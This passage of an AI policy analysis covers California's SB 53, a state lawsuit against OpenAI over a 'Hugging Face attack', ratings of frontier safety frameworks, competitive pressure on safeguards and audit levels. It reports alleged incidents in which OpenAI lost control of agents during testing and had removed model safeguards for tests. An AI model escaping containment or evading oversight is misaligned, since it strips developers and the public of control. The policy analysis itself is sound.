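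The Australian Government's *Guidance for AI adoption* comes closest to a fixed order. It is for organisations that are new to AI or use it in low-risk ways. Their first steps include naming a senior leader to be responsible, listing their AI systems, testing a system before using it and monitoring it afterwards. Stress tests and independent testing come later, so even this guidance postpones only the more demanding testing. It also tells readers they don't have to do everything at once.

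California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that covers the models they use internally and the security of unreleased weights. A developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. Vague commitments are presumably harder to violate. In February 2026, OpenAI rejected a watchdog's accusation that it had broken the state's AI safety law (Fortune, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new*, 2026).

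California brought a more serious case on 16 November, when it sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 publicly. The state wants a court to order changes and impose a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

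A court has yet to decide whether these allegations are true or amount to violations of the law. The state objects that OpenAI removed safeguards from models during testing, which OpenAI considers necessary to measure the models' capabilities. Both could be right, because removing safeguards for a test is much easier to defend if the developer has good reason to think the test environment will contain the model. The complaint alleges that OpenAI had no such reason.

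### Safeguards that outsiders can see

Developers may also test early because testing gets noticed. A company can publish a model's evaluation scores on release day, and journalists, customers and rivals will compare them. Access control offers nothing similar to publish, because when it works there is no incident to report, and a detailed description of who can reach which system could help an attacker.

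Outside raters mostly judge what companies publish. In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, drawing on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A framework that combined the best commitments from all twelve would have scored 54%. The assessment helps identify vague promises, such as those to "consider" a pause, and it covers security measures. But it scores written commitments, so a company could improve its score without changing any permissions, and thorough work on securing its systems might not raise the score at all. Anthropic's score also predates the current version of its policy.

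The assessment cites research suggesting that companies respond to public ratings, especially when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. If they do, ratings based on documents will encourage better documents, and perhaps the symbolic adoption that researchers suspected in hospitals. There is no direct evidence that any frontier developer has neglected access control to pay for evaluations. An incident can also reverse the incentive. After July, isolation and monitoring became important to OpenAI's reputation, and the company published a good deal about both.

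Competition probably weakens developers' commitment to adding safeguards more than their commitment to testing. A developer can use what it learns from a test whatever its rivals do, but a safeguard may slow it down while they carry on. Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause alone, the least careful will set the pace. OpenAI allows itself to relax its requirements if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, though it must announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. When Google DeepMind judges how much risk a release would add, it also considers what other public models can do and how well protected they are. This reasoning is sound for a single release, since withholding one model achieves little if an equally dangerous one is freely available. But if every developer reasons this way, they can all end up with weaker safeguards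 than any of them would have chosen alone.

Auditors with access to confidential information could give companies credit for safeguards that the public can't see. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover a company's information security, internal use of models and safety decisions, as well as its products. They recommend the first of their four assurance levels as a baseline for frontier AI generally, and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

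The difference between those two levels matters a great deal for basic practices. First-level auditors mainly assess a particular system. Second-level auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and look at risks across the whole organisation. A first-level auditor might confirm that a developer had run a hacking test competently without ever learning whether the test machines could reach the internet. A second-level auditor would be much more likely to find out, but only if someone thought to check.
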